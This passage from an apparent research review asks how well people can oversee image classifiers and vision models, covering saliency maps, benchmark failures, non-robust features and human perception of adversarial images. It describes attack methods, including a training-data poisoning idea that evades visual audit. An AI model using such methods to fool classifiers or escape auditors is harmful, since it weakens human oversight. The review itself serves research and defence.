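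The explanations that Yang and colleagues tested would give a worse trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms. Participants who had both saliency maps and helpful examples predicted 44% of errors, up from 33%, but the share of correct answers they predicted fell from 85% to 79%. If a classifier got 50 of 1,000 pictures wrong, people with these explanations would catch about 6 more errors and raise about 60 more false alarms. Checking another 66 pictures at random would find about 3 errors. The explanations seem mainly to have made people more suspicious of the classifier in general, and only slightly better at telling its errors from its correct answers.

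In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto propose that people interpret an explanation by comparing it with the one they would give themselves. In the barn photograph, a person would expect the saliency map to mark the building. If it marks the weathervane instead, they have a reason to suspect that the classifier will not answer "barn". The theory would also explain why people can miss errors when they use saliency maps. If a classifier relies on the right part of a picture but confuses one breed of terrier with another, the map will look much as the person expected.

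Saliency maps can also make people worse at predicting a classifier's mistakes. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, told online workers that a classifier had mislabeled a picture, showed them the correct label and asked them to pick the classifier's wrong answer from five options. In the better controlled of two experiments, one group saw saliency maps and another judged the same 200 pictures without them. The maps lowered accuracy from 73% to 63%. In an earlier experiment, which used different pictures for the two conditions, accuracy was 81% without maps and 73% with them.

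This does not contradict the results of Folke and colleagues. Maps can help people suspect that a classifier is wrong, but these workers already knew it was. They also did well without maps, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The four other options were random categories, so workers could often succeed by choosing whatever looked most like the object. Maps may have distracted them from that strategy, especially since each picture came with five. Shen and Huang suggest other possible reasons, including that the maps may be least accurate where the classifier fails.

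Accuracy fell most for two kinds of error. It dropped from 84% to 66% when the classifier had confused objects that look alike, and from 59% to 41% when the classifier seemed to have relied on the surroundings, for example by answering "shower curtain" for a bathroom that had no curtain. Only 18 pictures were of the second kind, but the result is discouraging because an auditor would hope to detect exactly this reliance on the background with a saliency map.

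Glasgow and colleagues tried a different aid in the second and third blocks of their baseball experiment. They also showed some participants the four photographs that the classifier's network represented as most similar to the one in question. These participants averaged 13.9 in the second block and 14.3 in the third, when they narrowly beat the strategy of always predicting success. They did better than the other participants when most of the similar photographs belonged to the category the classifier would choose, and worse when most did not.

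But they also became worse at recognizing baseball themselves. They correctly classified 98.9% of the photographs in the first block, but only 92.4% and 93.4% once they saw the similar ones. On one photograph, only 56% of them gave the right answer, compared with 99% of people who saw it alone. An overseer has to know the right answer to correct a wrong one, so an aid that leads people to group pictures as the machine does could help them predict its errors while making them worse at correcting those errors.

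### Pictures that people find easy

These experiments leave open how well people's difficulty recognizing an image predicts whether current models will fail on it. A few years ago, it was somewhat predictive. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy*, an article about a 2023 study, reported that the best models of the time did poorly on images that people found hard to recognize. The study's researchers thought that standard tests contained too many easy images to reveal this.

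Several tests from 2026 gave vision-language models pictures that people find easy. These models answer questions in words, so their failures include miscounting and misjudging directions as well as mislabeling objects. None of the tests measured whether people could predict where a model would fail, but the results show how often people would be wrong if they expected a model to succeed on every picture they found easy.

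Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested 25 models on 522 questions about photographs and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People got 93.1% right, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6% right and so failed on about 242 questions. People also said how confident they were, and they were unsure about only 63 questions. Even if GPT-6 Astra failed on all 63, about three-quarters of its failures were on questions where people felt sure of their answers.

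*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra again did best, but it found the right answer in at least one of three tries on only 65.6% of the questions, and on only 27.5% of the counting questions. Some of the failures would surprise most people. Four leading models all failed to recognize a panda hidden in zigzag stripes, for instance, and answered with animals such as a cat or a tiger. All four also said that a cartoon fox looking to the left was looking at the viewer. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found an even wider gap between people and models. Three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual tasks, while the best of six models solved only nine.

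The scores in *HumanSightBench* don't measure how often models fail on easy pictures in everyday use, because the researchers removed questions that models already answered reliably. Also, people could zoom in on the original images, while some models received resized copies.

*Humanity's First Exam* includes the most direct comparison of human and model difficulty. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 candidate questions, then compared their accuracy with that of 18 models on the 136 of those questions that made the final test. People did best on visual questions (84% correct) and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76%). Models did worst on visual questions (83%) and best on mathematics and procedures (98%). Across 19 narrower kinds of question, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64, so the kinds that were easier for people tended to be harder for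 models.

Human agreement on individual questions was not a useful predictor of model errors either. Models were right 89% of the time on questions that all four people had answered correctly, and 93% of the time on those that one person had missed. On visual questions, the figures were 81% and 88%.

The negative correlation probably would not hold for a random collection of pictures. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if it seemed easy for people and at least one model had failed on it at least once. This removed the questions that are easy for both or hard for both, which would make human and model difficulty rise together. The question-by-question comparison also covers a narrow range of human difficulty, because the final test excluded anything that fewer than three of the four people could answer. Severe blur in a photograph may still be a sign that a current model will fail,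 but these tests contain too few such pictures to tell.

Current evidence gives an overseer who finds a picture hard some reason to check the model's answer, but it doesn't justify skipping the check when the picture seems easy. This is a problem for belief projection, because people most expect the model to be right on pictures they find easy.

Overseers could predict failures better by learning which kinds of question models tend to get wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 31% of the models' wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, and 23% came from miscounting. People can remember that models are bad at counting even if they find it easy themselves. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* also found that, on a typical question that at least five models failed, 80% of the models that failed did so for the same reason, such as missing a decisive visual detail.

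Knowing the kind of question isn't enough to predict which individual answers will be wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* groups its questions into families of four that differ only in details such as names or layout. When one of the 12 best models failed a question, it usually answered the other three in that family correctly on all six tries. A model's success on one question is therefore only weak evidence that it will succeed on a nearly identical one.

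Another model's failure can be a better warning, because different models often fail on the same question in a family. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. Models answered it incorrectly in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions combined. Kelly and colleagues had checked that all four questions followed the same logic and had clear answers, so a person comparing them would have had little reason to single out that one. A program that learns from past failures might predict such failures better than a person.

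## Do image classifiers rely on real patterns that people do not use?

A model may misclassify a picture that people find easy because it has learned something false about the category, or because it relies on a real pattern that people cannot see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the second explanation covers many of the errors that adversarial examples cause. Other researchers had mostly blamed these errors on quirks of the networks or of the training sample. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that correlate with the correct label. An attacker can reverse these patterns with changes too small for people to notice.

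"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" calls adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive cue. If that is right, networks with fewer defects would still be open to attack unless their developers also steered them away from predictive patterns that people do not use.

### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

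Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number, such as how furry the picture looks. Suppose there are two categories, with the label $y$ equal to 1 for one and −1 for the other, and $f$ averages 0 over all pictures. The feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0,$$

which means that $f$ tends to be positive for the first category and negative for the second. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst small change $\delta$ to each picture:

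$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of changes that count as small. A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

A feature can be almost perfectly accurate and still be easy to reverse. For example, a picture might have 100 pixels whose values vary independently around a mean of $0.3y$ with a standard deviation of 1, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The sign of a single pixel gives the right label only 62% of the time. The average of all 100 pixels has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, so it is typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

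If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.6 against the label, the mean moves from $0.3y$ to $-0.3y$ and the classifier is wrong about 99.9% of the time, even though the shift is smaller than each pixel's ordinary variation. In a real photograph, some pixels might be slightly brighter for one category and others slightly darker, so the attack would look like faint grain.

A classifier that uses a single bold pixel, with an average of $3y$ and the same standard deviation of 1, is also correct about 99.9% of the time. After a shift of 0.6, it is still correct 99.2% of the time. Ordinary training does not favor the bold pixel over the 100 faint ones, because they are equally accurate on unaltered pictures.

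*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes an ensemble, which combines many weak cues, and a containment, which mixes a useful cue that is hard to change with a useless one that is easy to change. An attacker can reverse a containment by changing its useless part, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature even though its only predictive part is robust. The formal definition is therefore too broad to show that networks have found anything people lack, and the case for that rests on experiments.

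### Removing the fragile patterns

In their first main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to strip the non-robust features from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks:

1. They trained a network to resist attacks by showing it altered pictures throughout training, a method called adversarial training.
2. For each training picture, they took a different picture at random and adjusted its pixels until the resistant network represented it in nearly the same way as the first.
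3. They gave the adjusted picture the first picture's label. It should then contain the cues that the resistant network used for that label, while any other cues in it came from the random picture and had no connection with the label.
4. They trained a new network on the adjusted pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on normal pictures, with and without attacks.

As a control, they also rebuilt the pictures using an ordinary network in place of the resistant one.

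| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt with the resistant network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

An attack of size 0.5, spread evenly over a picture, would change each color value by less than 1% of its range. Networks trained in the ordinary way resisted attacks much better when they learned from pictures rebuilt with a network that already resisted them. Their vulnerability must therefore depend partly on the training pictures, not just on how networks learn.

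But the protection was limited. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with attacks that could change every color value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The network trained on rebuilt pictures got only 2.0% right, compared with 61.6% for one given adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks still seemed to exploit predictive patterns, which suggests that rebuilding the pictures had not removed those patterns.

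### Learning from labels that look wrong

The second experiment is stronger evidence that the fragile patterns are predictive. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, then picked a new label for each training picture and altered the picture very slightly so that the network would give it that label. A picture might still look like a cat to a person but carry the label "deer". They trained a second network only on the altered pictures with their new labels, and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

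With randomly chosen new labels, the second network learned to recognize cats from pictures that mostly didn't look like cats. It correctly classified 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 10% for guessing, and 87.9% of photographs from nine broad ImageNet groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) examined a weakness in the random version. The alterations can slightly strengthen visible cues for the new label, and a network might learn from those. Ilyas and colleagues controlled for this with a version that moved every label one place along the list, so that all cats were labeled "deer" and all deer were labeled "dog". The visible cues were then strongly misleading, so a network that learned from them would call a normal cat a deer, while one that learned from the fragile patterns would call it a cat.

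The network trained on shifted labels gave the correct label for 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures and the shifted label for 16.2%. It got 64.4% right on the ImageNet groups. When the researchers made the alterations with an attack-resistant network, the result reversed, and the new network gave the correct label for 5.8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and the shifted label for 65.5%. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests and got similar results, with 62.0% correct for random labels and 33.4% for shifted ones.

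Learning from wrong labels does not by itself prove that a network uses hidden patterns. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training pictures that it got wrong, and labeled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures got 49.7% of normal pictures right. Wallace concluded that the wrong answers had passed on information about what the first network had learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that this information must include useful features, or the new network would have failed. That seems right, but those features could be easy for people to see. In their own example, a network labels green pictures as frogs, and another network could learn from those labels that frogs tend to appear against green. In the original experiment, it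 is the tiny size of the alterations that suggests patterns people do not notice.

The experiment also does not show how much an ordinary network relies on such patterns when it can use visible ones too. Adversarial training, which discourages their use, lowered accuracy on normal pictures from 95.3% to 90.8%, so they may add just a few percentage points on CIFAR-10 beyond what more robust cues provide.

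The result also means that people who audit training data by looking through the pictures can miss a serious problem. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, pointed out that somebody could add the faint pattern for "deer" to every cat picture and keep the label "cat". An auditor would see normal-looking cats with correct labels, but a network trained on them could learn that the deer pattern means "cat" and then label normal deer as cats. If somebody did this to all ten categories, the figures from the shifted-label experiment imply that the network would give the wrong neighboring label 43.7% of the time and the right one only 16.2%. Testing the network on normal pictures would expose the problem.

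### Attacks that exploit no predictive pattern

Nakkiran mainly argued that some adversarial examples are simply defects of one network. Nakkiran made such examples by altering pictures so that one network gave a chosen wrong answer while ten similar networks still gave the right one. The altered pictures fooled the targeted network about 99% of the time, but they fooled a newly trained network in the same way only 0.8% to 1.7% of the time. Standard attacks fooled a new network 52.1% to 82.5% of the time, depending on the type of change allowed.

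Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with the new attacks. The second network got less than 3% of normal pictures right and gave the shifted label more than 70% of the time, so it had learned nothing useful from the alterations. With standard attacks, the network gave more correct labels than shifted ones under one limit on the changes (33.2% against 27.3%) but fewer under another (23.7% against 40.4%). Networks evidently can learn from the fragile patterns, but they don't always rely on them more than on visible cues.

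Nakkiran also showed that small, deliberate changes to a picture can fool a network even when there are no fragile patterns to learn. The network had to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, and 10% of its training labels were wrong. A rule based on overall brightness would withstand very large changes. But a network trained until it had memorized almost all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on nearly every test picture after a change about one-ninetieth as large. Stopping the training early avoided the problem.

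Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from predictive patterns. They claimed that fixing defects in networks would not eliminate the examples that do.

How common each kind is depends on the size of the attack. Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks with the same design and training procedure as the target network but different starting weights. If an alteration fooled the target but barely affected the other four, they counted it as an adversarial bug, meaning one that exploits no predictive pattern. On CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks were bugs by this measure when each color value could change by only 1 step out of 255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3 steps, 14.5% at 5 and 0.2% at 8.

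Small random changes to a picture, such as flips, crops and slight rotations, also undo one kind of attack far more often than the other. When Crawford and colleagues applied such changes, the network returned to the correct answer on 85.7% of pictures attacked with Nakkiran's method, but on only 4.5% of those attacked in the standard way. An overseer could therefore catch many bugs by running a picture through the network several times with small variations, but a stable answer would not rule out an attack on a predictive pattern.

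A training method called sharpness-aware minimization, which favors solutions that still work after small changes to the network's weights, cut the share of bugs in the weakest attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not make the predictive patterns harder to manipulate, whereas adversarial training roughly quadrupled the change an attacker needed to manipulate them.

### Pieces of what people see

People may recognize some of the predictive patterns that classifiers use. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suspected that many fragile patterns are small pieces of familiar things, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose. An attacker could change such a piece without altering the animal's overall appearance, and the change would look meaningless on its own.

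To test this, they trained networks on altered pictures with new labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had, so that only fragile patterns were useful. They then tested the networks on pictures rebuilt to contain only sturdy, mostly visible features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing. With random labels, the networks got 21% to 23% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 24% to 31% on the nine ImageNet groups, where it gives 11%. With shifted labels, they got 22% to 24% on the ImageNet groups but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10. Even the CIFAR-10 scores were above chance, although visible features should have pushed them below it.

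At least some fragile patterns therefore overlap with what people see, although the scores were modest and other patterns may not. The overlap would explain why rebuilding the pictures gave limited protection, since a picture that keeps the whole cat also keeps its whiskers. People can also guess machines' labels for adversarial images, which suggests that they can perceive some of the cues.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether the patterns are generally useful, arguing that a truly useful feature should help with more than predicting labels. They trained networks on three tasks that need no labels: matching different versions of the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing added noise. They then added a simple classifier to each network to see how much the network had learned about the categories.

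Li and colleagues measured accuracy as a percentage of what the same kind of network achieved when trained on normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features kept at least 79.1% of that accuracy on every task, while those trained on non-robust features kept as little as 30.7%. With larger photographs in 200 categories, the lowest figures were 67.2% for robust features and 13.4% for non-robust features. Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained on different tasks, even when the networks had the same design. They concluded that the non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that suit one way of learning.

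This is good evidence that the patterns are narrow, but not that they are false. A pattern could reliably distinguish cats from deer in new photographs without helping to fill in a missing patch. Many current vision systems learn partly by matching pictures with text, so these results mean an auditor can't assume that such a system relies on the same fragile patterns as a classifier trained on labels. The experiments on fragile patterns mostly used small pictures and older network designs, so they show that such patterns exist but not how much today's leading models depend on them.

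### Hidden knowledge or a lens flare

A pattern can predict the label without being a property of the things in the picture. The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes this point about the work of Ilyas and colleagues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). Buckner argues that researchers have wrongly assumed that a network must be detecting either random noise or a real feature of the world. It could also be detecting an artifact, a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between the world and the instrument observing it.

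A lens flare is a familiar example of a pattern that is informative but produced by the instrument. It helps show where the light is coming from and how strong it is, but nobody at the scene would see its row of glowing discs. Buckner also describes cycling through a German forest where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably set off a visual migraine. The migraine's jagged shimmer predicted that forest perfectly, since it appeared nowhere else during Buckner's stay in the country, but it was produced by Buckner's visual system and was not a feature of the forest.

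A pattern can be real even if people can't see it. Most people have three types of color-detecting cell, but many birds have four and can see striking contrasts in plumage that looks dull to people. Buckner counts those contrasts as real patterns in the plumage. Some of the patterns that networks detect may be real in the same way.

Predictive success doesn't settle which it is. Buckner connects this problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", but the two rules make opposite predictions about later emeralds. W. V. Quine suggested that people favor concepts like "green" because evolution shaped them to notice similarities useful to their ancestors. That gives people some reason to trust their own concepts,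 but it does not show that unfamiliar ones are worse.

One of the two ways Buckner proposes to check whether a pattern is real is to look for it with several quite different methods, since an artifact of one method is unlikely to appear in all of them. By this standard, agreement among Crawford's four networks is weak evidence, because the networks shared a design and training procedure. The poor results that Li and colleagues found on other learning tasks give some reason to suspect artifacts.

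The other way is to intervene. Taking migraine medicine would remove the shimmer without changing the forest, which would show that the shimmer was not part of it. If scientists could make a protein fold differently by using a pattern that a network found in proteins, they would have strong evidence that the pattern was more than an artifact. An auditor could photograph the same object with another camera. If the pattern disappears, the first camera probably produced it.

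If a fragile pattern gives a system knowledge that people lack, an overseer who rejects every answer without a visible reason will reject some correct ones. The overseer would have to judge the system by its results. Attackers can easily reverse the pattern, so the overseer would also have to keep them away from the system's inputs. Adversarial training could reduce the system's reliance on the pattern, but would also make it somewhat less accurate. Without such training, Ilyas and colleagues warn, no explanation of the system's answers can be both meaningful to people and faithful to how the system works.

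If the pattern is an artifact, it may stop being useful when the operator changes the camera or retrains the network, as with the scanner marks in medical images. The overseer would then need to learn where the pattern comes from before relying on it. People can use an artifact as a tool once they understand its source. For example, the Doppler effect makes a passing train's horn seem to change pitch, which could mislead a listener who had never heard of it, but forecasters use the effect to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

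## Can people see the cues in adversarial images?

Overseers could deal better with the fragile patterns in photographs if they could see them, whether those patterns are real features or artifacts. Researchers have often assumed that people cannot see them. In 2015, Nguyen and colleagues created images that contained no obvious object, yet a network confidently labeled them as familiar things. They described some of these images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", although they had not tested this on people.

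Later experiments tested people on adversarial images, and most found that people's responses were better than chance. This could mean that people can detect something in the image when asked about it, that they use the same cue as the machine, or that they would notice something wrong without prompting. Only unprompted noticing would help an overseer, who usually sees one version of a picture and has no particular reason to suspect it.

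### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone reported eight experiments on five sets of adversarial images, with 1,800 participants. In seven of the experiments, they told participants about a machine that labels pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its labels.

Four of the experiments used 48 of the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had created to fool AlexNet, such as a golden blob that it labeled a bagel. When participants had to choose between AlexNet's label and one taken at random from another image, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. They also tended to prefer its top label to its second, such as "bagel" to "pretzel". With all 48 labels on the screen at once, 88% of participants picked AlexNet's label more often than chance.

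Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that counting the people who beat chance reveals little about how often they agreed with the machine. Someone who picks labels at random will match AlexNet on one of the 48 images on average, so a participant who matched it on two counted as beating chance. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with it on even half of the images. The table sets the original counts beside the averages that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data:

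| Images and task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Colored static, eight images to choose from | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
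| Altered handwritten digits, nine options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with a misleading texture, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Both summaries are correct. Suppose everyone has a 10% chance of matching the machine on each of the 48 images. The probability of matching it fewer than twice is

$$0.9^{48} + 48 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{47} \approx 0.04.$$

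About 96% of people would therefore beat chance, even though they disagreed with the machine nine times out of ten. About 26% of people guessing blindly would match the machine at least twice. The original count also included half of the people with exactly one match, which raises the figure for blind guessing to 45%.

Firestone defended the original measure in a signed review, published in the journal eLife alongside the paper by Dujmović and colleagues. He compared the dispute to testing a diet that somebody has called totally ineffective. Researchers could measure the dieters' average weight loss or count how many lost any weight. If 95% lost some weight, the diet is not totally ineffective, however small the average loss. In the same way, the count of people who beat chance is enough to refute the claim that the images are "totally unrecognizable". But the average is more informative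 for an overseer, who has to judge individual images.

The averages also hide large differences between images. One of the patterns that AlexNet labeled "chain-link fence" looks like a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 images, people who saw all the labels agreed with the machine no more often than chance. Firestone replied that this test was deliberately difficult, and that participants often answered too quickly to have read every label. When people had only two labels to choose from, they tended to prefer the machine's on 45 of the 48 images.

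### Surface resemblance

People can often pick the machine's label without knowing what led the machine to it. For example, AlexNet labeled a glowing orange curve "volcano". A person choosing between "volcano" and options like "baseball" and "penguin" could sensibly guess "volcano" from the color alone.

Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation with ten of the patterns and four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. The researchers then replaced the random labels with ones that shared visible features with the image, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve. Agreement fell to 28.5%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The network was more than 99% confident in its answer with all 1,000 ImageNet categories available.

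Firestone objected that the researchers had chosen the competing labels by eye, so it was no surprise that other people found them tempting too. The original study did not claim that people would pick the machine's label out of 1,000, and Firestone thought both sides agreed that participants were making educated guesses. This is a fair defense of the original claim, but it also means that the 74% agreement is weak evidence of a shared cue. The network may well respond to orange, but something else in the image must lead it to choose "volcano" over "table lamp", and people evidently did not detect it.

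Zhou and Firestone made a broader conjecture about systems that recognize ordinary pictures as well as people do. If an attack adds a visible pattern and reliably fools several such systems, they expect the images to tend to look like the attack's target to people. Dujmović and colleagues ran a related test with 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labeled the same way. People picked the networks' label more often than chance when the other labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the other labels shared features with the image. The networks therefore seem to have shared a cue that people did not use.

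On a new set of static images, which the researchers made to fool the networks AlexNet and ResNet-18, people did no better than chance overall or on any single image. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people may miss some patterns only because eyes and screens cannot resolve such fine detail, not because people and machines have different concepts. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason, since other attacks change an object's color or pose, which anyone can see. A tool that magnified faint detail would help only if the problem were eyesight.

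### Faint changes to photographs

An attack on an ordinary photograph leaves a recognizable object in the picture, which can easily hide any effect the added pattern has on people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made the object harder to recognize by showing each picture for only 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns.

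In one study, researchers used ten networks to design changes that would make a machine mistake one animal for another, such as a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake. They also blurred the networks' input to imitate the human eye. Each color value could change by up to 32 steps out of 255, enough for people to notice on the screen. The 38 participants had to choose between the two categories.

Any added noise can make a picture harder to recognize, so the researchers also showed people pictures to which they had added the same pattern upside down. These pictures almost never fooled the networks. People made more mistakes when the pattern was the right way up than when it was upside down. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same experiment and put the difference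 at 4 to 9 percentage points.

In another test, both answer choices were wrong. Participants might see an airplane altered to make an AI system classify it as a dog, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the attacker's target more than half the time, so the alteration conveyed something about the target category rather than only degrading the image.

According to Elsayed and colleagues, the changes generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. In a version of the cat and dog test without a time limit, 50 people got 13.5% of the altered pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the upside-down controls. Veerabadran and colleagues caution that the changes may have caused some of this gap by hiding useful parts of the animals.

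The main experiments used fainter changes of 2 to 16 steps and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given category. For example, they might see two versions of an omelet, one altered toward "cat" and the other toward something else, and choose which looked more like a cat. About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments. They chose the version altered toward the given category about 53% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

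With changes of only 2 steps, people in the omelet type of experiment chose as the attack intended 52% of the time. A network that had not helped design the changes did so 85.3% of the time. If an observer detects the pattern in a share $s$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest, the expected rate is

$$0.5 + 0.5s.$$

By this calculation, people detected the pattern in about 4% of the pairs, and the network detected it in about 71%. The human effect is tiny but real, since it appeared consistently across hundreds of participants. It also depended on comparing two versions of a picture, and an overseer normally has only one. When people had to name what was in a single altered picture, they made few errors even with changes of 16 steps.

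### Changes designed with attack-resistant networks

People respond much more strongly to adversarial changes when the network used to design them has had adversarial training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Changes designed with an ordinary ResNet-50 barely affected the answers. When the changes were designed with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of the time people no longer reported the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the changes disrupted people's answers.

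These effects were not simply due to larger changes. Gaziv and colleagues measured the size of a change by combining the changes $\delta_i$ to all 150,528 color values in a picture, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{150{,}528} \delta_i^2}.$$

The 90% and 60% figures are for changes of size 30. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. A change of size 30, spread evenly over the picture, would alter each value by $30/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 7.7% of its range. Elsayed and colleagues allowed changes of up to 12.5% and got a far weaker effect using networks without adversarial training, even though their participants saw the pictures more briefly.

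The likely explanation is that adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns. An attacker then has to alter sturdier features that people also use, such as the shape of an animal's face. This finding is the best evidence that people and machines can share cues, but it applies to networks trained this way. Even then, people typically needed a change about twice as large as a similar network did for their answers to shift as much.

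Wichmann and Geirhos argue that researchers use the term "adversarial example" too loosely when they talk about people. They do not count merely difficult pictures, visual illusions, or ambiguous drawings such as the one that looks like both a rabbit and a duck as adversarial examples. To fool a machine, an attacker can start from almost any picture, choose any wrong category in advance, and get that answer with a tiny change. For example, a ResNet-50 labels a photograph of bananas a crocodile after an attacker alters each color value by at most 1% of its range. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change of that size could make a person see a crocodile.

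None of these experiments met that standard. The faintest changes in the study by Veerabadran and colleagues were below 1% but moved people's choices by only 2 percentage points. Gaziv and colleagues came closer, because they could start from many kinds of picture and choose the target. But limiting the change to 1% per color value would cap its total size at $0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 3.9, roughly one-eighth of the size they used.

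The conjecture could still be wrong. An attacker can calculate how each pixel affects a network's answer but cannot do the same for a person, so researchers have to use networks as stand-ins for people when they search for images that affect human answers. Networks that resemble human vision more closely might help them find images with stronger effects on people.

### Recognizable shapes in the noise

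Attacks on ordinary networks may also involve cues that people use, even if the added pattern looks like noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that each network's pattern contains fragments of recognizable shapes. They used 270 networks to compute attacks on each of 200 photographs. For each network, they made ten copies of the photograph with slightly different random noise, then averaged the 2,700 patterns for that photograph. Much of the noise canceled out, and shapes such as the outline of a shark emerged.

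People who saw only the averaged patterns, rescaled to make them easier to see, picked the original photograph's category from a list of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% expected from guessing. The attacks were meant to cause any wrong answer, and they worked partly by adding something like a photographic negative of the object, which reduced its contrast. A person who recognized the shape would therefore know what the object was but not what the machine would mistake it for.

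The recognizable areas caused much of the drop in accuracy. On average, four test networks classified 81.8% of the original photographs correctly. Adding only the part of the pattern inside the object's outline cut this to 32.2–37.0%, depending on the attack method, while adding only the background part cut it to 60.6–69.0%. This fits Springer and colleagues' suggestion that many fragile patterns are small pieces of familiar things.

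People may not be able to spot the shapes in an adversarial photograph, where the pattern is faint and the real object is in full view. Patterns from a single network look like noise to people, and a separate network categorized them no better than chance.

As networks become more accurate, attacks on them may also align less with the cues people use. In *Adversarial Alignment* (2023), Linsley, Feng and colleagues attacked 283 networks using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, looking for the smallest change to each photograph that would alter a network's answer. They compared the locations of these changes with maps of the parts that people had found important for recognition, such as an animal's face. Fooling more accurate networks required larger changes (a correlation of 0.70), but those changes matched the human maps less well (−0.53).

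The most accurate network got 89.6% of ImageNet pictures right. Its average correlation between the attack and the human map was −0.15, meaning the attack tended to fall on parts that people considered less important. A network with 79.0% accuracy had a correlation of 0.38. Larger changes should be easier to see, but people may dismiss them as harmless noise if they don't affect the animal's face. Linsley and colleagues did not test whether anyone noticed the changes, and their results cover networks available by 2023.

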